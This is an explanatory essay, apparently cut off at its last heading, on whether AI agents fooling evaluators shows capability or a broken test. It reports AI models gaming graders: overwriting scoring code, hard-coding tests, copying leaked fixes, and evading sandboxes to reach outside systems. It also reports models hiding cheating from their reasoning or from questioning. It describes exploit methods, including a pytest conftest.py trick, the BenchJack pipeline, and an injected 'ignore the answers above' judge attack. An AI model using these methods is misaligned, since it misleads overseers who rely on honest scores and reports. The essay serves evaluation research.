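# Whether fooling an evaluator should count as capability evidence or as an evaluation failure

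## What does it mean to fool an evaluator?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. Someone gives the system a set of tasks, a program or a person decides whether each result passes, and the score is the share that pass. Developers use these scores to compare models, customers use them to choose products, and government institutes use them to judge whether a new model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network.

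AI models sometimes pass an evaluation by exploiting a weakness in how it is scored. Such a pass might be evidence of capability, since the model found a way to pass, or a failure of the evaluation, since it accepted work that should have failed. The right interpretation might also depend on what someone wants to claim from the score. The answer depends partly on which passes count as exploits, and the organisations that run evaluations do not all define these the same way.

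### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps, is told to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. A test program runs the function on three lists, [3, 1, 2], [8, 5, 9, 6] and [40, 7], and compares each output with the right answer. The agent opens the test file, finds the lists, and writes a function with a hard-coded answer for each, such as [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. The function passes all three checks and scores 100%, but it returns any other list unchanged, so [2, 1] comes back as [2, 1].

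The task here is the instruction plus the conditions for success. The evaluator is whatever decides if the work passes. In this case it is a grader, a program that scores automatically; for an essay or a research summary it might be a model judge (a second language model that scores or compares answers) or a human judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares all three. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they tend to reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Model judges can handle free-form work but need calibrating against human judges, who cost the most. The guide also separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent did, from the outcome, the state of things at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The sorting grader has no access to the transcript and checks only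 three outputs, not the code.

The construct is the ability that a test's designer wants to measure with the task. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyzes benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, in these terms. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the key. Any claim about how well a model reasons is an inference from that score. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for this kind of validity.

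The score in the sorting test is accurate, since three checks ran and all three passed. Those passes support the conclusion that the agent can satisfy a check whose contents it can read, but not that it can write a sorting function.

### Capability and propensity

Most conclusions of this sort are about capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from capability in similar terms in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*.

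*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the contrast between capability and propensity mathematically. For capability, it uses a standard model from psychological testing, in which the chance of passing a test item is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises around that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises it. With propensities, too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. For example, an agent with no risk aversion makes reckless bets, while one with a great deal of it never bets. The paper therefore gives each item a range of propensity levels within which the system is likely to succeed.

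The hard-coded sort breaks the capability model in a specific way. Estimating θ from passes only works if harder items are harder to pass. But copying three expected outputs into a function takes about as much skill for a sorting problem as for finding the shortest route through a road network, provided the test file contains the answers. Passes then no longer depend on b, and the estimate of θ climbs without any of the programming skill it stands for. The run does reveal something about propensity: the agent could have sorted or copied, and it copied. It may well have been able to sort. (Whether the copying demonstrates some other ability is a separate argument.)

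### Exploits, surprises and honest mistakes

Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the centre's old evaluation logs for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, sorts what they found into two categories.

Grader gaming means exploiting a gap in automated scoring to score well without doing the intended task. The hard-coded sort is one example. CAISI found another, in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a line that halts a program when some condition is false). The model commented out the assertion instead. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes a real case similar to the sorting example. Agents had to sort lists of up to 10,000 elements within a time limit, and they could edit the test files. One agent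 sorted the lists with Python's built-in function but altered the clock so that it gave falsely fast times.

Solution contamination means gaining access to information that improperly reveals the answer. Suppose the sorting agent finds a finished function in a forgotten folder and pastes it in. This function really does sort, and it would pass a thousand lists as easily as three, yet the run is no evidence that the agent could have written it. CAISI's logs contain a run in which GPT-5 downloaded a published write-up of a hacking challenge and searched it for the secret string that counts as the answer. In another, o3 looked up a newer version of the software library it was supposed to repair. CAISI's objection is that a programmer fixing a bug in real work can't look ahead to how somebody else fixed it. (Training data contamination is a different problem, in which test material gets into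 a model's training data before the test begins.)

An agent can persuade an evaluator to accept a wrong answer only if the evaluator reads the answer. Suppose a model judge or a person grades the sorting function by looking at the code. The agent submits a broken function with a confident comment that it handles every case, and the judge passes it. The weakness was in the judge's assessment, not in a leaked answer or a bug in a test script. Hamin and Edelman's phrase for grader gaming refers to an "automated scoring system", which could be stretched to include a model judge but hardly a person. Persuasion works differently enough from grader gaming to be treated separately, whether the judge is a model or a person.

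A surprising pass isn't always an exploit. An agent that answers the sorting task with one line calling Python's built-in function has done the job, unless the instructions ruled that out. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy. The model found a loophole that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the evaluator marked it as a failure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* draws a similar line for internet access during a hacking challenge. It treats consulting documentation or a public database of factored numbers as legitimate, but not looking up a walkthrough. A workable rule of thumb is whether the person who set the task would still call it done if they knew exactly how the agent did it.

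An agent can also pass the tests despite an honest mistake. Suppose it writes a real sorting function that drops repeated numbers, so that [5, 5, 1] comes back as [1, 5]. None of the three test lists contains a repeat, so all three checks pass. The grader's output is the same as for the hard-coded version, and someone would have to read the code or the transcript to tell the two apart.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran into this problem with *EvilGenie*, their benchmark for reward hacking, the general term for getting a high score in ways its designer did not intend. They gave agents programming-contest problems along with the test files, but held back up to ten test cases per problem. A program that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one looks like hard-coding, but some of these programs were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of those had failed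 only one hidden test. Other programs were hard to classify, such as one that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for every large one. They call these heuristic solutions and class them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, though they grant that someone might see them as a best effort.

### Three definitions of cheating

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task actually works, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

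*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says a model cheats when it takes an action outside the task's scope, or one that the rules explicitly forbid, to reach its goal by a shortcut or unintended solution. Failed attempts also count.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, defines cheating in its own suite of software tasks as a model improving its performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Its examples come from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

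All three definitions cover the obvious cases, but the hard-coded sort is slightly harder to classify. Its passes don't measure sorting ability, so it is cheating by Hamin and Edelman's standard, and AISI includes hard-coded answers to programming tasks among the known examples. It is less clearly cheating under METR's wording, because a readable test file might be a bug or a convenience, and the instruction never prohibited special cases. METR's *MALT* (2025), a dataset of labelled agent transcripts, labels hard-coded solutions separately from "generalized reward hacking", and METR suggests that they might be less relevant than attempts to bypass the scoring.

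The definitions differ more sharply on a run from CAISI's logs. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, an agent has to use a named software flaw to produce some effect on a target server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding under the load. The grader checked only whether the server was unresponsive, so the run passed.

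CAISI counted this as cheating because the task was meant to measure skill with that flaw. But its instructions at the time did not require the agent to use the flaw. They limited the agent to the information, files and machines it was given, and the server was its assigned target. AISI's definition, read literally, does not clearly apply, because no rule forbade the attack and it was at best arguable that the attack was out of scope. Under METR's definition, the answer depends on whether a check that accepts any dead server is a "bug". CAISI has since added a rule that such an attack will count as a failure. With that rule, all three definitions give the same result for the same behaviour.

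Disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Gabor and colleagues report that Google's Gemini rewrote the test script before its last test run, although its solution was already correct by the original script. They class this as reward hacking. If the rules had forbidden touching the script, AISI's definition would probably cover it as well. But the score would have been right without the edit, so there is no damaged validity or improved performance to object to.

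None of the three definitions requires that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI uses the word cheating "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". NIST explains that the model's intent doesn't matter for measurement, only whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. An agent that misunderstood the sorting task gets the same misleading 100% as one that set out to trick the grader.

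Intent is also hard to establish. When AISI asked models about actions it had classified as cheating, they often described those actions as allowed, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up hacking walkthroughs. Intent does matter for propensity, and NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a serious issue in its own right. But fooling an evaluator, as meant here, means only getting a pass that doesn't show what a pass should show.

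### What exploitation does to a score

Suppose a model truly solves a share p of its tasks. The evaluator accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, and f is called the false positive rate. The pass rate is then

score = p·t + (1 − p)·f

With p = 0.30, t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, correct solutions contribute 28.5 percentage points to the score and wrong answers that the evaluator accepts contribute 7, for a total of 35.5%. If the model learns to exploit the evaluator and f rises to 0.40, wrong answers contribute 28 points and the score rises to 56.5%, though the model still solves only 30% of its tasks. At the old false positive rate, it would have to solve about 55% of them to get the same score.

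Honest mistakes that the tests miss are enough to produce the initial f of 0.10, without any exploitation. The missing 5% in t is good work that the evaluator rejects, like the flight booking. In extreme cases t can fall close to zero. Gabor and colleagues identified nine contest problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid outputs, and for some of these the accepted output was arbitrary. This is like asking for a list of people sorted by age and accepting only one order for two people of the same age. An agent can hardly pass such tests without hard-coding the answers or changing the tests.

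Copied solutions don't fit the formula well. They belong in the (1 − p) share because the model has not solved the task, but they are correct and the evaluator accepts nearly all of them. Adding more test lists lowers f for hard-coded functions but not for copied ones. Also, p measures performance during the evaluation, so an agent that could have sorted the lists but chose to hard-code them adds nothing to p.

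*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same relation to model judges and shows that the score is too high when p is below f/(f + 1 − t) and too low when p is above it. In the example, that threshold rises from two thirds to about 89% when f rises to 0.40. Weak models gain the most from this rise because they produce more wrong answers that the evaluator might accept. The score of a model that solves 10% of its tasks would go from 18.5% to 45.5%, a gain of 27 points, compared with 21 for the model that solves 30%.

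If t and f are known, anyone can solve the formula for p to get p = (score − f)/(t − f), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that is also used for medical screening tests. For the score of 35.5%, it returns the true 30%. For the score of 56.5%, someone who still believes that f is 0.10 would get about 55% and mistake the exploitation for skill.

An evaluator's error rates can differ between models even when no model is gaming it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model judge mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's t − f, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced an estimate that confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. Anyone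 relying on the correction therefore has to check that t and f hold for each model, using answers marked by hand.

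## How do AI agents pass automated checks without doing the task?

A grader usually checks something simpler than the task, such as whether a few tests pass, whether a string matches a stored one, or whether a server has stopped responding. An agent can pass such a check without doing the task in several ways, and testers have caught models using all of the main ones. It is less clear how often this happens. Published rates range from 0.1% of runs on one benchmark to every run on one task, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the agents could access and what each team counted as a case.

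### Five ways past a grader

The most direct method is to change the scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to solve programming-contest problems in Rust. The model replaced the function that evaluates submitted code with one that always reported success. It then submitted the same minimal program for every problem and scored an accuracy of 1.0.

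One defence is to restore the original test files before scoring, as the benchmark SWE-bench Verified does. Its tasks are real bugs from open-source software, and a fix counts if the project's tests pass. CAISI found five models editing test files there, o4-mini most often, but none of them gained anything by it. Restoring the original files doesn't stop an agent from adding new ones, however, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that does this. The tests run in a program called pytest, which automatically loads any file named conftest.py. The agent adds a nine-line file with that name, and the benchmark leaves it in place when it restores its own test files. When pytest loads the new file, it changes every test result to a pass, and the grader records the bug as fixed. Wang and colleagues wrote this exploit themselves, so it is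 evidence of a flaw in the benchmark rather than of what models do unprompted.

Agents can also leave the tests alone and fit the code to them, as with the hard-coded sorting function. CAISI found o4-mini doing this on five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, by removing existing checks from the code or adding special logic for the tested cases. In the run with the commented-out assertion, the bug report had suggested a proper repair, removing duplicates among some keys and values. Restoring the test files doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't changed them.

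Agents can also read an answer that the grader has stored. METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The grader computed the right answer with a kernel known to be correct, then ran o3's kernel, timed it and compared the two results. o3 submitted code that searched back through the functions then running until it found the grader's answer, and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip to finish. The result was correct and seemed to take almost no time.

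Sometimes an agent finds the answer in published material outside the grader, as GPT-5 did when it downloaded a write-up of a hacking challenge. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI audit mentions a larger case, in which Scale AI caught models with search tools looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. In software tasks, the published fix may already be on the agent's machine, because a project's folder often contains its full history, including changes made after the bug report. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by printing that history and copying the fix.

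In the last route, the agent produces the effect that the grader checks for, but by the wrong means. It doesn't tamper with anything or use a leaked answer. GPT-4o did this when it flooded a server with random data. CAISI found such passes by five models (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o). The passes clustered on a few of the benchmark's 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loophole. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several such loopholes.

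### One model at 0.7% and at about 30%

METR's report is also an early record of how often a frontier model engaged in reward hacking, and the rate varied widely between task sets. METR ran an early version of o3 on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a smaller set of research-engineering problems such as making a training script run faster. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs. On RE-Bench it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run.

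METR suggested a few explanations. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may also have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected the model to its tools was different. METR did not try to separate the effects of these factors.

Later work gives some support to the point about difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's data files, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so the same model will probably cheat more on a test made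 of hard tasks than on an easy one, even with the same safeguards.

METR's methods for finding hacks may also have widened the gap. Many HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, so unusually high scores can't reveal a hack. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspect runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, METR's staff first checked abnormally high scores, and when they found a hack, they read every o3 run in that family of tasks. This turned up many failed hacking attempts that the search for high scores had missed. The report doesn't describe a similar follow-up for HCAST.

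METR compared a model-based monitor with a search for high scores on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitor caught four hacks and the search caught three, with two caught by both. Five cases are too few to calculate much from, but each method missed at least one, and METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

METR also paid people to do the same tasks, with more pay for better scores, and knows of only one who used the kind of hack it saw from models. METR says people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did.

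### Attempts and successes

CAISI's audit of its old logs produced much lower figures. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the crashed servers, they succeeded by cheating in 4.8%. All four figures are lower bounds because people confirmed each case that CAISI's search tool found, but the tool may have missed others.

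These percentages also average over models that behaved very differently. All five successes from gaming the tests on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini. The reported 0.2% is those five out of 2,490 logs, since five models each tried the 498 tasks once. The rate was 1% for o4-mini and zero for the other four models.

Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. On Cybench, all 14 models in that part of the analysis tried at least once to guess the flag, a secret string, from the wording of the challenge, and some did so in most of their runs. None guessed correctly. Agents on Cybench and CVE-Bench also edited their own practice copy of the target's source code to remove its protections, which had no effect on the real server. Someone who counted attempts instead of successes would have described the same models as cheating routinely.

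AISI did count attempts, in the study it published in July 2026. It examined five models on its own cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent also has to find a flag, and which set rules about what it may attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, there were 475 runs for each model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

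| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way for the rates at the top of the table. The order of the three OpenAI models could therefore easily be chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. (This treats the runs as independent, which is generous if the models tried the same tasks repeatedly.)

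AISI got these numbers by using a language model as a monitor. The monitor read the full record of each run, including reasoning and actions, and labelled both the run and its individual steps. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and measured how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. AISI still treats the results as lower bounds. They don't measure how much cheating inflates AISI's published scores, because staff read transcripts by hand before publishing. As far as AISI knows, no success in those scores came from undetected cheating.

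The Decoder reports that the OpenAI models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured the task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no harm. AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

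AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt cheating more or less often. It concludes that how developers train a model matters a great deal, not just how capable the model is. Five models from two companies are too few to settle this, but a more recent report also supports it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

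Other evidence seems to conflict with this. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may be compatible, because AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked, whereas a model can pass an impossible task only if its exploit works, which takes skill. CAISI's Cybench logs fit this reading. Every model tried guessing flags, but only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models in the set, found solutions online and used them.

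### Asking the model

If models cheat because they misunderstand the task, clearer instructions should fix most of it. METR tested whether o3 misunderstood by asking it, after it had produced a plan for a hack, whether the plan was in line with what the user wanted. The model answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

METR added different instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, ran each version 20 times and recorded whether the model's first response contained a plan to hack. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that this prompt was contrived and that the model could probably tell.

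A year later, AISI got less candid answers when it asked its models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since METR asked the model to judge a specific plan, whereas AISI's models had to bring up the behaviour themselves.

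The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it decides for each step how much reasoning to write. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action. AISI also saw models consider whether a step would be cheating and then take it.

### How exploitable are the benchmarks?

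All of these rates depend on what a model happened to try. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, instead worked out how high a program that solves nothing could score on popular benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported the first results in April. The program scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general AI assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer).

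Wang and colleagues' paper, from May, describes BenchJack, an automated system that finds and exploits flaws in benchmarks. It directs a coding agent through three steps. The agent first installs the benchmark and identifies the points where the grader handles anything a tested model could influence. It then searches for eight known types of flaw, such as answers the model can access or a grader that runs code the model wrote. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it to score as high as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

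BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks examined. The exploits scored close to 100% on nine of them, and only AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, was below 90%. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The benchmark-wide flaws caused nearly all the damage. The most vulnerable benchmarks were those in which the agent and the grader share an environment, and those in which the grader relies on test output that the agent could have altered.

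The team also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost every repair stopped the original exploit, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained easy to exploit because no small patch can separate an agent and a grader that run in the same place. On the four sounder benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of navigating websites, though a better attacker than BenchJack might still find an exploit. The share of OSWorld tasks found to be exploitable rose from 73% in the April results to over 90% in the paper.

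These numbers measure what a determined attacker can do with time to study the grader, not the share of published scores that are fake. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a more restricted attack on 1,860 command-line tasks. Three frontier models were told to find shortcuts but could not read the grader's code. They hacked 22% of the tasks, including some from Terminal-Bench, where BenchJack had hacked nearly all of them. BenchJack had access to the scoring code, but it also looked for one exploit that would work everywhere, so the two studies differ in more than access. Still, the contrast is consistent with METR's guess about why o3 hacked RE-Bench so often.

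In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave two small open models the job of improving a machine-learning program, in a folder that also contained the script that measures its performance. The agent altered the script in half the runs, although nobody had suggested tampering. When the researchers scored the work with a clean copy of the script kept outside the folder, tampering no longer affected any result. There were two versions of the agent, each with half the runs, so an exact 50% may mean that one version always edited the script and the other never did. Any edit that changed how the script computed or reported the result counted as attempted tampering, and one of the models, TinyLlama, is weak enough that some edits may have been mistakes.

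An agent's score can also be inflated in a way that may involve no wrongdoing by the model. An agent consists of a model and a software wrapper, which passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands. If the wrapper's developer puts the answers in those instructions, the score goes up, and the record may show that the model simply followed them. Wang and colleagues treat this as cheating by whoever runs the test, and they required their exploits to use a default or minimal wrapper. An audit called Meerkat also separates cheating by the wrapper from cheating by the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the audit found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, involving four models.

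### Why the rates are not comparable

Put side by side, the main results look contradictory:

| Source | Tasks | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | HCAST, o3 only | Attempts and successes | 0.7% of runs |
| METR | RE-Bench, o3 only | Attempts and successes | About 30% of runs |
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Successes | 0.3% of runs |
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Successes | 0.1% and 0.2% of runs |
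| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench | Successes | 4.8% of runs |
| AISI | Its own hacking tasks | Attempts | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, by model |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | Command-line tasks | Shortcuts found on request | 22% of tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten agent benchmarks | Purpose-built exploits | Over 90% of tasks on nine |

An agent's cheating rate depends partly on what is counted. Suppose a model makes 1,000 runs, tries to cheat in 100 of them, succeeds by cheating in 10, and passes 200 in total. It tried to cheat in 10% of its runs and succeeded by cheating in 1%, while 5% of its passes came from cheating. Any of these figures could correctly be called its cheating rate. The last is the one that matters for a score, but neither METR's figures nor AISI's include it.

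The choice of denominator explains only part of the gap. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes in hacking challenges involved cheating. That is about 15% of all runs, still some fifty times CAISI's figure for Cybench. The rest of the gap must come from other things, such as newer models or a more thorough search.

Internet access may explain differences elsewhere. CAISI gave agents internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software the tasks needed, which also allowed o3 to look up newer code. An agent without a connection can't do that, but it can still search the local files, as the models in Gui's closed environment did.

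People who have read the same transcripts may also count cheating differently because they define it differently. On one of METR's tasks, agents often assumed wrongly that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. CAISI's figures would exclude these attempts because the agents gained nothing from them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of 3,810 passing runs, keeps two counts. A pass is "unearned" if the solution doesn't reflect the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. It counts as reward hacking only if there is also evidence that the model exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work.

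The effect of cheating on a model's score depends on which tasks it cheats on and whether it would have failed them otherwise, not just on how often it cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate in the AISI study was an unremarkable 12.6%. Yet Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete grew by an order of magnitude when cheating runs counted as successes.

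Small changes in the set-up can greatly change how often agents cheat, even when the models and the definition of cheating stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of their submissions, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

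## How do wrong answers win over judges that are language models?

A model doesn't have to touch any files to fool a model judge, because the wording of its answer can be enough.

### What the judge reads

A model judge receives one block of text containing marking instructions, followed by the question and the answer. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness. The judge then writes a verdict, which a script extracts. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, it picks the better of two answers, and a model's score is its win rate against a fixed baseline model. If the right answer is known, the text can also include it, and the judge only decides whether the answer being marked matches it.

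Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out itself what a good answer would be. If it can't, it still has to give a verdict, and it may rely on features that often accompany good answers, such as length or a confident tone.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested nine biases in judges that are language models. In one example, a correct answer states that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, and a wrong one states the reverse but cites an invented textbook. Other versions claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer, or pad that answer with extra words. The researchers counted how many verdicts each addition changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

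Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% by GPT-4o, the two older judges. It changed at most 6% for any of five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down. But emotional tone and invented citations affected the newer judges as strongly as the older ones. Adding a fake citation to the better answer often turned the newer judges against it, which could be sound judgement. In many of the test pairs, both answers were correct and one was less clear, so these results show what sways a judge but don't measure how often it accepts a wrong answer.

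Judges from different developers can also be biased in opposite directions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and Gemini judges favoured answers padded with filler, Claude leaned towards the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was about neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually preferred the longer one, as they should. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including assertive wording and claimed authority, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

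### Length control and the null model

Length was the first of these biases to cause serious trouble for a public leaderboard. In early 2024, AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the opponent for every model, over 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself was 50% by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

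They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

P(win) = σ(model + φ · tanh(d) + instruction)

As before, σ is the function that turns a number into a probability. The model term is the difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term is how hard this instruction is for them. The difference in length, d, is measured in standard deviations, and φ is the weight the judge gives it. Because tanh levels off, extra length helps less and less. Once the regression has estimated these terms, setting d to zero gives the win rate the model would have had if both answers were equally long.

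After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% with the same two prompts. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models that improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07). But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it asked for.

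A few months later, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, attacked the same leaderboard with a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same reply to every instruction. They first tried replies that relied only on persuasion, such as one with the statement that it met the criteria for accuracy, relevance and completeness and deserved a high rating. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons.

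The reply that worked imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It included the punctuation that normally closes an answer, so the text after it looked like part of the marking instructions. That text contained an instruction to ignore the answers above and a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers, so the judge seemed to be comparing two identical blanks. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two equal answers, and the fake task put the null model's label first. The researchers designed the reply to work whichever order the real answers were in.

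This reply alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix of near-gibberish found by random search raised that to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The prefixed reply's uncorrected win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction raised it because the reply was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, both slightly above the best real models.

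The attackers needed to know the layout of the judge's prompt and to query the judge many times, but they didn't need the test questions. They tuned the prefix on a different, public set of instructions.

### A colon as a correct answer

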